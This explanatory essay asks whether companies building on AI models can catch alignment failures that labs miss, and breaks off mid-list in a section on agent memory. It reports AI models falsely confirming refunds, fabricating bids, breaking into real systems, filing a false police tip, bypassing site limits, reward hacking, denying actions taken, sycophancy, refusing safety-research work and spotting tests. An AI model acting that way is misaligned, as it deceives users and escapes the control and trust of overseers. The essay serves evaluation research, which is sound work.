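# Can application teams' evaluations catch alignment failures that AI labs miss?

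## What is an alignment failure, and who is in a position to notice one?

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can then write text and operate other software. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models. These model developers, or labs, test each model before release and then sell access to it. Thousands of other companies use these models to build products, from coding assistants to customer service tools.

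An alignment failure occurs when a model acts against the intentions of its user, its operator (the company running the product) or its developer, despite being able to carry them out. Labs search for these failures before releasing a model. Companies that build products on the model also test those products and keep records of what happens in them, mostly for commercial reasons, and those records could contain failures that no lab has found.

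### From the lab to the customer

Suppose an online shoe shop wants an agent to deal with its customers. An agent is a model that can take actions through software as well as reply. The application team, which builds the product, writes standing instructions that allow the agent to refund a return within 30 days of delivery and require it to pass anything above $100 to a human. The team also connects two tools, one to look up orders and one to issue refunds.

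When a customer types a complaint, the shop's software sends the instructions and the conversation to the model. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model returns a reply for the customer. The scaffold is everything around the model (the instructions, tools, memory and the loop itself). The trace is the stored record of one run, with inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results in order.

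According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build agents, an evaluation of "an agent" always covers the scaffold and the model together. The guide also separates the trace from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the guide's refund example, the test checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. It also checks the refund's status in the shop's system. For tone and clarity, the test uses an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score another model's output or trace. LLM judges can score open-ended text, but their scores vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders.

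The lab, the customer and the application team each see only part of what happens. The lab knows how it trained the model and how the model behaved in the lab's tests, but it did not write the shop's instructions or build the refund tool. The customer sees the chat and, some days later, a bank statement. The application team has the instructions, the traces and the payment records, though it may never read most of them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, warns that a passing score can conceal dangerous actions the agent took along the way, so a pass rate can't replace reading the traces.

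### Four ways for a refund to go wrong

- Alignment failure: a customer has a right to a refund and the agent writes that it has issued one, but it never called the refund tool. The tool was working, and the same model has used it correctly in hundreds of similar conversations.
- Inability: the agent calls the tool, but in a long conversation about two orders it mixes up the order numbers and refunds the wrong one.
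- Misuse: a customer who has kept the shoes pastes in a forged note from a "store manager" approving the refund, and the agent pays.
- Software fault: the agent calls the tool correctly and the tool returns "success", but the payment system has dropped the request.

In every case except the forged note, the customer may read the same sentence and receive no money. A team can therefore learn little about the cause from a complaint alone, but can usually learn much more by checking the trace and the payment record together.

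A similar false confirmation occurred in Vending-Bench 2, a test in which Andon Labs gives a model one simulated year to run a business. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Claude Opus 4.6 set a profit record of about $8,018, partly by lying to a customer that it had processed a refund. Claude Opus 5 later reached a mean balance of $11,182 in a Vending-Bench run while fabricating supplier bids. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation does not prove the model would behave that way in a live business.

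The definition depends heavily on the model having been able to act differently, and it is not obvious what that means for a program. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses a related test. It classes harm against the developer's intent as misalignment if the system caused it "knowingly", and as a mistake if the system did not know. A system counts as knowing if the reason for the bad output is intrinsic, meaning that it lies inside the model or its training. This does not require anything like conscious thought, and the reason counts even if the model cannot put it into words and researchers could detect it only from the model's internal activity. An extrinsic reason lies outside the model and its training, as when a model jokes about death to a user who, unknown to the model, is at a funeral.

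Shah and colleagues' test sorts the shop's cases fairly well. When the agent confirms a refund it never issued, the conversation the model is processing shows that the tool call is missing, but when the payment system silently drops a request, nothing the model receives could reveal it. They consider only harm and only the developer's intent, which is narrower than the definition used here. They also say that their categories overlap. For example, if the agent identifies the manager's note as a forgery in its written reasoning and pays anyway, that is both misuse and an alignment failure.

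### Where researchers draw the borders differently

Alignment failures are hardest to distinguish from inability, but there is decent evidence that the two are distinct. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks that contained both a useful cue and a distractor, an instruction that was not part of the user's request. GPT-5.5 had the highest capability but comparatively low alignment with the task, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment stayed close to its capability. If misaligned behaviour were only a lack of skill, GPT-5.5 should have had the highest alignment too.

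Individual cases can still be hard to classify. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audits 100 failed runs by twelve models. In 24 of them, the agent's behaviour collapsed, for example into malformed tool calls or identical resubmissions, which nobody would call misalignment. In 72, the agent mishandled evidence about what the task required. One common pattern, seen in 21 runs, was that the agent ran a check that printed the violation but never fixed it in four submissions. The trace alone may not show whether the model was unable to connect the printout to its own work, or was able to and didn't.

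Other researchers use "misalignment" much more broadly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, counts ignored instructions and false reports of success, but also code that just breaks the project. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) includes any wrong choice of tool, such as when an agent sends $30 but the user wanted to request $30. Under the definition used here, that is inability unless something indicates that the model could tell the two tools apart. Security researchers use different terms. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses "capability misuse" for the agent's own overreach, such as deleting a production database to free up storage. Rates of "misalignment" from different studies therefore can't be compared without checking what each study counted.

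Whether a behavior is an alignment failure also depends on whose intention counts. In one airline-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic notes that the model failed the test as written but found a better solution for the user. An airline might consider using the loophole a failure.

Even a lab with full access to its own model can change its mind about whether an incident was an alignment failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. The prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September Anthropic reclassified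 the incidents as misalignment. By then its researchers had re-run the models from points in the original traces, editing the evidence about whether the systems were real to see if the models acted differently. For the model behind the most serious incident, stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference until the evidence was unambiguous. An application team will often have less evidence than Anthropic had in July.

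### What a test of the model alone can establish

The most a lab could learn before release depends on what it tests. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of testing. The right-hand column applies them to the shoe shop.

| Level | What the evidence concerns | At the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
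| Model | Properties that come from training | Whether training rewarded honest reports of completed actions |
| Response | Outputs for fixed inputs | One set question about a late return, one scored answer |
| Interaction | Conduct over many turns | Whether the agent asks for a missing order number, and keeps to the policy when the customer argues |
| Deployment | The whole system within a workflow, with its policies and human oversight | Whether refunds reach the right people, given real customers and a busy supervisor |

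They express the deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training), S is the scaffold, and C is the context, which covers who the users are, what the task is and who oversees it.

The argument starts from two clinical advice tools built on the same model. One passes the user's question to the model and returns the first response. The other has a scaffold that makes the model ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the first tool answers the question as asked, while the second points out what information is missing and gives no recommendation until the user supplies it.

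Any test of the model alone gives a result, g(M), that is the same for both tools because they contain the same M. But the tools behave differently, since f(M, S₁, C) ≠ f(M, S₂, C), so g(M) cannot determine B. Statisticians say that B is not identifiable from M. This conclusion fails only if S and C stay fixed or have no effect, and neither is usually true across thousands of products.

This result is sound but modest. One counterexample proves that scaffolds can matter, but not how much they matter for serious failures, and in the clinical case the scaffold almost guarantees the difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues do add a small experiment, in which the same scaffold changed one model's behaviour greatly and another's not at all.

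Shah and colleagues argue that misalignment is a property of the AI system itself and not of its setting, so examining the model is enough to assess it "for specific inputs". This is closer to the previous view than it seems, because most of what a scaffold does reaches the model as input: instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and earlier turns. A lab that could test every input would find every bad output without examining any application. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lab can predict which inputs thousands of application teams and their customers will produce. The scaffold also affects what happens after the output. If the shop's refund tool refuses any amount above $100, a model that asks for $5,000 has misbehaved just as badly as it would have without the limit, but the refund is not paid.

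Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a rule that evidence from one level supports claims at that level and gives only an "upper bound" for the levels above. The first part seems right, but the second is doubtful if it means that behaviour can only get worse at higher levels. In their own clinical example, the scaffold improves behaviour.

They then audited 16 public benchmarks, with two independent coders scoring them on eight aspects of interaction. None measured whether a system helps its users check its answers, and only one even partially addressed whether users can steer how the model works. Realistic data did not fix this. WildBench draws its tasks from more than a million real chatbot conversations but still scores a single response. The audit covers published benchmarks, not the labs' private tests. The researchers concede that a different set of aspects would have produced a different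 audit. They also expect the objection that companies already measure their deployed products, but doubt that those measurements capture alignment.

### Three senses of "miss"

A lab can miss a failure by not testing for it, by testing for it but not seeing it, or by seeing it but misjudging how often it would occur. Anthropic's security incidents roughly illustrate all three.

Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no intended solution within its scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An application team can help with gaps like this without special skill in alignment, because its customers and tools create situations that nobody at the lab thought of.

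But the failures also took place inside the lab's own evaluations, and people overlooked them. One incident happened in January 2026 but was found only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 runs had left out the relevant traces. Pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also hide failures by changing how the model behaves, and it makes the failures that do appear harder to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. Live traffic at a shoe shop has the advantage of being real, but the original incidents show that a model can treat real systems as simulated too.

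Finally, Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same behaviour in its system cards, the reports that labs publish about a model's tests, but it underestimated how severe the behaviour could be. A lab could also underestimate how often a behaviour occurs. For example, it might see a false refund confirmation once in 10,000 test conversations and reasonably treat it as rare. At the shoe shop, where many customers ask twice whether the money is on its way, the rate might be one in 200. To correct the lab's estimate, the shop would need to report both the number of false confirmations and the number of conversations in which the question came up.

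## Why do labs' own tests miss failures?

A lab can test a model at length and still miss failures that appear once people use it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give three reasons: tests cover too few situations, their prompts differ from what users send, and models can often tell when they are being tested. The researchers tried to reduce all three problems by replaying past conversations with an unreleased model. Their results give a fairly good idea of how much a well-resourced lab can forecast.

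### Too few situations

A lab mostly finds the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. To measure a new kind, someone has to imagine it, write prompts that might provoke it and decide how to score the replies.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an older but well-documented example. The update made the model sycophantic. The model flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so this behaviour went against the company's intentions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

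OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed test cases, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, though OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

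The A/B test had another weakness. OpenAI trained the update partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also use those ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would tend to do well in them.

The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made clear the problem that the tests had missed, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. But ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product. If the problem had appeared only in another company's product, OpenAI would have had to rely on that company to notice it, or on whatever traffic it was allowed to keep and read.

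OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. The new tests should catch another sycophantic model, but they don't help much with a failure nobody has identified yet.

### Prompts that few users send

Labs often choose test prompts because they are difficult, dangerous or likely to make a model misbehave. This is a sensible way to test for severe harms that ordinary users would rarely trigger, but a score on such prompts doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in normal use.

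OpenAI's challenging prompts, for instance, are real prompts that had made models misbehave before. On these, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5 (4.1% against 1.8%), but in real ChatGPT conversations it gave them less often (19.7 against 35.2 per 100,000 replies). None of four models produced extremist content on the challenging prompts, but in real conversations they produced it at rates of 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

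### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues propose an alternative, deployment simulation, which starts from a random sample of what people actually typed. Suppose model Y is in use and the lab wants to release model X.

1. **Sample.** The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and delete the rest.
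2. **Regenerate.** Model X writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. **Audit.** An automated pipeline searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the lab's list.
4. **Estimate.** For each kind on the list, an LLM judge with a fixed prompt labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the researchers run the same judge on X's real conversations and compare the rates.

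The rate of misbehaviour c is r_c(X → Y) when X answers prefixes from Y's conversations, and r_c(X) once X is in use. The method works better the closer the first rate is to the second. If the judge flags K replies out of N, the forecast is (K + ½)/(N + 1), which stays above zero even when the judge flags nothing. The error is the larger of the forecast and the true rate divided by the smaller, so forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of two if the true rate is 10.

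The forecast can fail because people send the new model, X, different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate these two causes, the researchers also replayed X on prefixes from its own conversations after release. Any gap between X's behaviour in that replay and its real behaviour must come mainly from the environment.

Each simulation covers only one reply, which seems to make failures that build up over a long exchange harder to catch. However, when the researchers simulated several turns in early experiments, they saw no meaningful improvement.

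### How good were the forecasts?

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their forecasts before the release and revised them afterwards, having improved the simulation, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the revisions were final. They made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect.

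The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting the direction of change. Among rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Three of the challenging prompts' six errors were on extremist content, where every model scored zero, so the prompts could not predict any change. All 13 cases involved disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, because OpenAI has no challenging prompts for the misalignment categories. Across all categories, including misalignment, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of these larger changes 84% of the time.

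The simulation did less well against a simple baseline that assumes each rate will stay the same as it was for the previous model. The researchers had expected the simulation to beat this baseline. For GPT-5.4, it scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, which favored the baseline. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8.

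The misalignment categories varied a great deal. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have done work it has not done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
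| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the top row, misreported tool results became about three times as common, and the simulation forecast this increase almost exactly. This failure resembles the shoe shop's false refund confirmation, as does the one in the third row, which occurs in about one in 390 replies in real use.

The forecast in the bottom row, for calculator hacking, was the furthest off. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. A user who thinks the model looked up a figure might trust it more than a bare calculation. Williams and colleagues class this as reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. If they had assumed the rate would stay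 the same as GPT-5.2's, they would have been off by a factor of only about three.

The researchers attribute most of this error to the simulated environment. They suspect that the software generating the simulated replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and have since changed it. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI trains the model and runs ChatGPT, yet a mismatch between its simulation and its own product hid most of a behaviour it already knew about. It would presumably find another company's refund system much harder to imitate.

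Researchers can also use the simulation to look for failures that are not yet on the list. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that their automated audit would have revealed it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misalignment.

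The researchers set the audit's detection threshold at one in 35,000. If a behaviour occurs at that rate, the sample should contain about 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than ten is about 0.5%. They assumed that the audit always catches a behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which is optimistic for an automated judge. For known behaviours, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of measurement at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, so labs still need targeted tests for rare and severe harms.

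### The traffic that the simulation leaves out

All of these forecasts cover only ChatGPT conversations whose users let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the API (which other companies' software uses to call a model), and conversations with file attachments.

The sample excluded the kind of traffic that most application teams produce, which is a major limitation when judging what those teams might add. The shoe shop's agent calls its model through an API, so the sample contained nothing like its conversations with customers.

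Williams and colleagues say coverage depends largely on simulating enough conversations and having a sensitive enough audit. That holds for the population they sampled, but ten times as many ChatGPT conversations would still contain no refund tool. They accept that their forecasts depend on which traffic they use. Replays of older public chats also gave useful, though weaker, forecasts, so some information carries over between populations. But those were ordinary chats too, and the researchers say agents would need separate validation.

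OpenAI can observe some agents at work because it monitors the coding agents its own employees use. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 of these internal sessions to test whether replay works when agents use tools heavily. They had another language model simulate the tool results, because an unreleased model acting on live systems might do the damage they were trying to forecast, and rebuilding every outside system as it had been at the time was impractical.

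At first, a judge model that saw one real and one simulated continuation mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. So replay can probably work for agents too, but only for someone who holds these records, which for the shoe shop's agent is the shop.

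### Tests that models can recognise

Even if a lab could think of every situation to test, evaluation awareness would still be a problem, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.4% of real conversations. For simulated deployments, the figure was 5.1%, according to OpenAI's earlier post. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

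GPT-5.2 sometimes mentioned an alignment evaluation in its written reasoning without being asked about tests. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

This matters only if models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In its 2025 research on what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before acting. Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This correlation between what Claude wrote and what it did doesn't prove that its belief caused the behaviour. Models may also misbehave more when they think they are in a test, as in Anthropic's rebuilt security incident. A lab therefore can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than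 the rate in its tests.

Sometimes a lab doesn't trust its test results enough to report them in full. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognised the tests when it didn't say so. Anthropic chose not to report the full results because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind.

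The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has examined what reveals to a model that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) separate the environment (how realistic the user and the tool results seem) from the task itself. For a sample of real use, they took logs of their institute's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a language model summarise each session as a task, then ran the same tasks in a simulated version of Claude Code, which they had built by inspecting the requests that the real one sends to Anthropic.

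Three Claude models had to pick out the test from a pair of sessions, one real and one simulated. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. So for ordinary tasks, carefully imitating the real environment removed most of the clues that a session was a test.

The institute's actual alignment tests were easier to recognise. The model works as a research assistant inside an AI lab and has opportunities to sabotage safety research, sometimes on its own replacement. All three models could still tell these scenarios from the institute's everyday coding. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes, which better tool results would not hide. Souly and colleagues think this may be partly unavoidable, because models probably don't do such sensitive work in real deployments yet. If they did, they would be suspicious there too,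 and the tests would be more representative than they look.

The institute found no sabotage by these models or by GPT-5. An LLM judge flagged a few cases, but every one that humans reviewed was a false alarm. The researchers caution that their tests would not catch a model that sabotaged research only when it was confident of escaping detection.

The researchers did find that two of the models often refused to help with safety research, and they ran into this themselves while working on the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text for them because the research involved deception. They had made a routine request in an ordinary chat, and they noticed the refusal because they needed the text formatted.

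### Failures that sit unread in the records

A test can also provoke a failure that nobody sees until much later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that some of the forms were for visas.

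Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judges that the behaviours had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed over the summer. It does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can check that judgement only where a victim has spoken publicly.

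Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the incident came to light two months later. The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the tip.

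Anthropic had set aside its blackmail and murder scenarios for Haiku 4.5 because they were too recognisable. The false tip required only a real web page and a vague task, not an exotic scenario.

The number of records a lab produces helps explain the delay. After finding the fourth of its security incidents late, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. But Anthropic ran this search after the incidents, when it already knew what to look for.

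Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects outside websites, but for now Anthropic will have to test with imitations of the web pages that its customers' agents actually visit.

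## Does a model behave differently inside an application?

Even a perfect imitation of the web pages would leave out the customers' scaffolds. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model sold through an API can run in any number of scaffolds, most of which its developer neither builds nor controls. In controlled experiments, scaffolds often have a small effect on behaviour on average, but the effect can be large for a particular model in a particular scaffold, and the same scaffold can make one model behave better and another worse.

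### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same test questions, first in a direct call and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal (declining harmless requests that sound dangerous). The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs:

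- ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes down a thought, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent. The model drafts an answer, a second copy with different instructions criticises the draft, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce. One call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer one each, and a final call combines their answers. A worker sees only its own sub-question.

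Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of answers to direct calls were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% for multi-agent. Gringras decided in advance to treat differences within two percentage points as equivalent, and both scaffolds met that standard. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which is 7.3 points below direct calls, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. Scaffold type explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while benchmark choice explained 15.1%.

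The average results give little support to the premise that scaffolds bring out hidden misbehaviour, but the results for individual models are less reassuring. The table gives changes from the direct call in percentage points.

| Model | Safe answers, direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
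| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

In the sycophancy questions, a person with stated views asks for the model's opinion, and the score is the share of answers that don't simply agree. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models moved by only 0.4 points, so a team that read only the average would miss both of these large changes.

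Gringras found a possible reason for Opus's decline. When Opus split a question into sub-questions, about half the time they mentioned the person's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted agreeing with the person in 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. The analysis was exploratory and shows a correlation. The questions that prompted such mentions may also have been harder to resist.

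The near-zero result for ReAct also calls for some caution, because the setup tested was very different from the shoe shop's agent. The model's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and it used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, the scaffold made a single call to the model, much like the direct one.

### How much of the change is in the measurement?

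Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, which explains much of the damage from map-reduce. When the model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers answered without them. The final call included the options, but the model had to choose among them based on the workers' answers.

To check this, Gringras put the answer options back into every worker's prompt and re-ran 200 bias and truthfulness questions. Opus had given 189 safe answers in direct calls and 157 under map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2 recovered between 40% and 66%, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery. But for Opus at least, most of the apparent loss of safety on these questions came from the missing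 options.

Question format can also change a score without any such scaffold. On 220 matched items, models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. Bias scores rose from 94.3% to 99.2%. A program read the multiple-choice answers while an LLM judge scored the open-ended ones, so part of each gap may come from the scoring.

Scoring also caused problems in the over-refusal benchmark. An earlier version of the analysis detected refusals by searching for keywords, and Gringras later replaced this with an LLM judge. The keyword scorer would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it showed a 14.2-point fall in one measure of how DeepSeek handles borderline requests, while the judge showed a 3.6-point rise. Scaffolded models tend to write out more of their reasoning, which a keyword search can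 misclassify as partial compliance. If an application team's failure rate jumps after it changes its scaffold, the team should therefore check the scorer before blaming the model.

Few applications ask multiple-choice questions, but the map-reduce result is still relevant because many of them split up tasks and pass on only part of the information. If the shoe shop's scaffold asked one worker "Does this customer deserve a refund?" and left out the 30-day rule, it would make the same kind of error.

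The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of calls. In a follow-up with 300 bias questions, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest chain changed accuracy by less than four points for every model. The most aggressive chain lowered accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Where the passage plainly contained the answer, models replied "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4% in direct calls. A team could easily add such an instruction for safety and make its product less useful.

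Vishwarupe and colleagues also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model in their smaller experiment, which used 180 transcripts from three models in four scaffolds. The scaffolds ranged from a plain chatbot to one that told the model to help users check its answers. Coders who did not know which scaffold had produced a transcript scored that help from 0 to 2. The checking scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 in all four scaffolds. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. Because the checking scaffold asked for the behaviour that the coders scored, these results are mostly evidence about which models follow such an instruction.

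Neither experiment tested for scheming, sabotage or destructive actions. Gringras describes the four benchmark properties as proxies, and it is unknown whether more dangerous behaviour would vary at least as much between scaffolds.

### A bank assistant that can act

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the shoe shop, using a simulated bank whose assistant can refund fees, make transfers and block cards. Four mid-sized open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, each handled 156 cases in each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored both the agent's actions and its messages.

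The scaffolds' averages were again close, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But Qwen3.8-flash-next's score varied by 11.5 points across scaffolds. It was the best of the four models when a second copy reviewed each action, and the worst when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them all in its prompt. Another model's score varied by only 1.9 points. The test of whether scaffold effects differ between models fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

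Missing information again accounted for some of the failures. In the search scaffold, agents broke the rules in 17.1% of episodes where the search had not returned a relevant section, compared with 10.3% where it had. The reviewer, which saw the whole manual and the conversation, cut violations from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests.

But most of these violations probably aren't alignment failures. More than half involved cancelling a loan outside the permitted conditions, usually because the model had miscounted the days since the customer signed, which is a capability failure. No scaffold fixed this. The reviewer didn't help with this rule at all, presumably because it was the same model and miscounted too.

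In 26% of episodes with a violation, the agent took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. Typically, it cancelled the loan, and when the customer asked for an exception, it replied that the deadline had passed and it could not cancel, so the chat alone looked like a correct refusal.

The scaffold could explain some of these denials, even though they look like deception. They were most common (41% of violations) in a scaffold that made the model write its list of actions before its message. In several episodes, the model noticed its date error while writing the message, after it had already listed the cancellation. The customers' second messages were also scripted as if the model had refused, which may have prompted the denial. A lab testing the model without this output format might never see the behaviour, and a bank that saw it could wrongly conclude that the model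 was lying.

### Memory and long sessions

Many applications keep notes from earlier sessions, but a lab's short test usually has none. In Huyut's bank, adding 80 harmless entries of customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in more detail in *Remembering More, Risking More*.

They first showed why a simple count over time can mislead. They ran an email agent on 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, as it approached collapse. Violations piled up, but they also piled up for an agent with no memory, because the messages themselves were becoming more numerous and sensitive. To isolate memory, the researchers:

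1. built up a memory from the first part of a stream of ordinary work and froze it;
2. gave the agent a fixed set of test requests;
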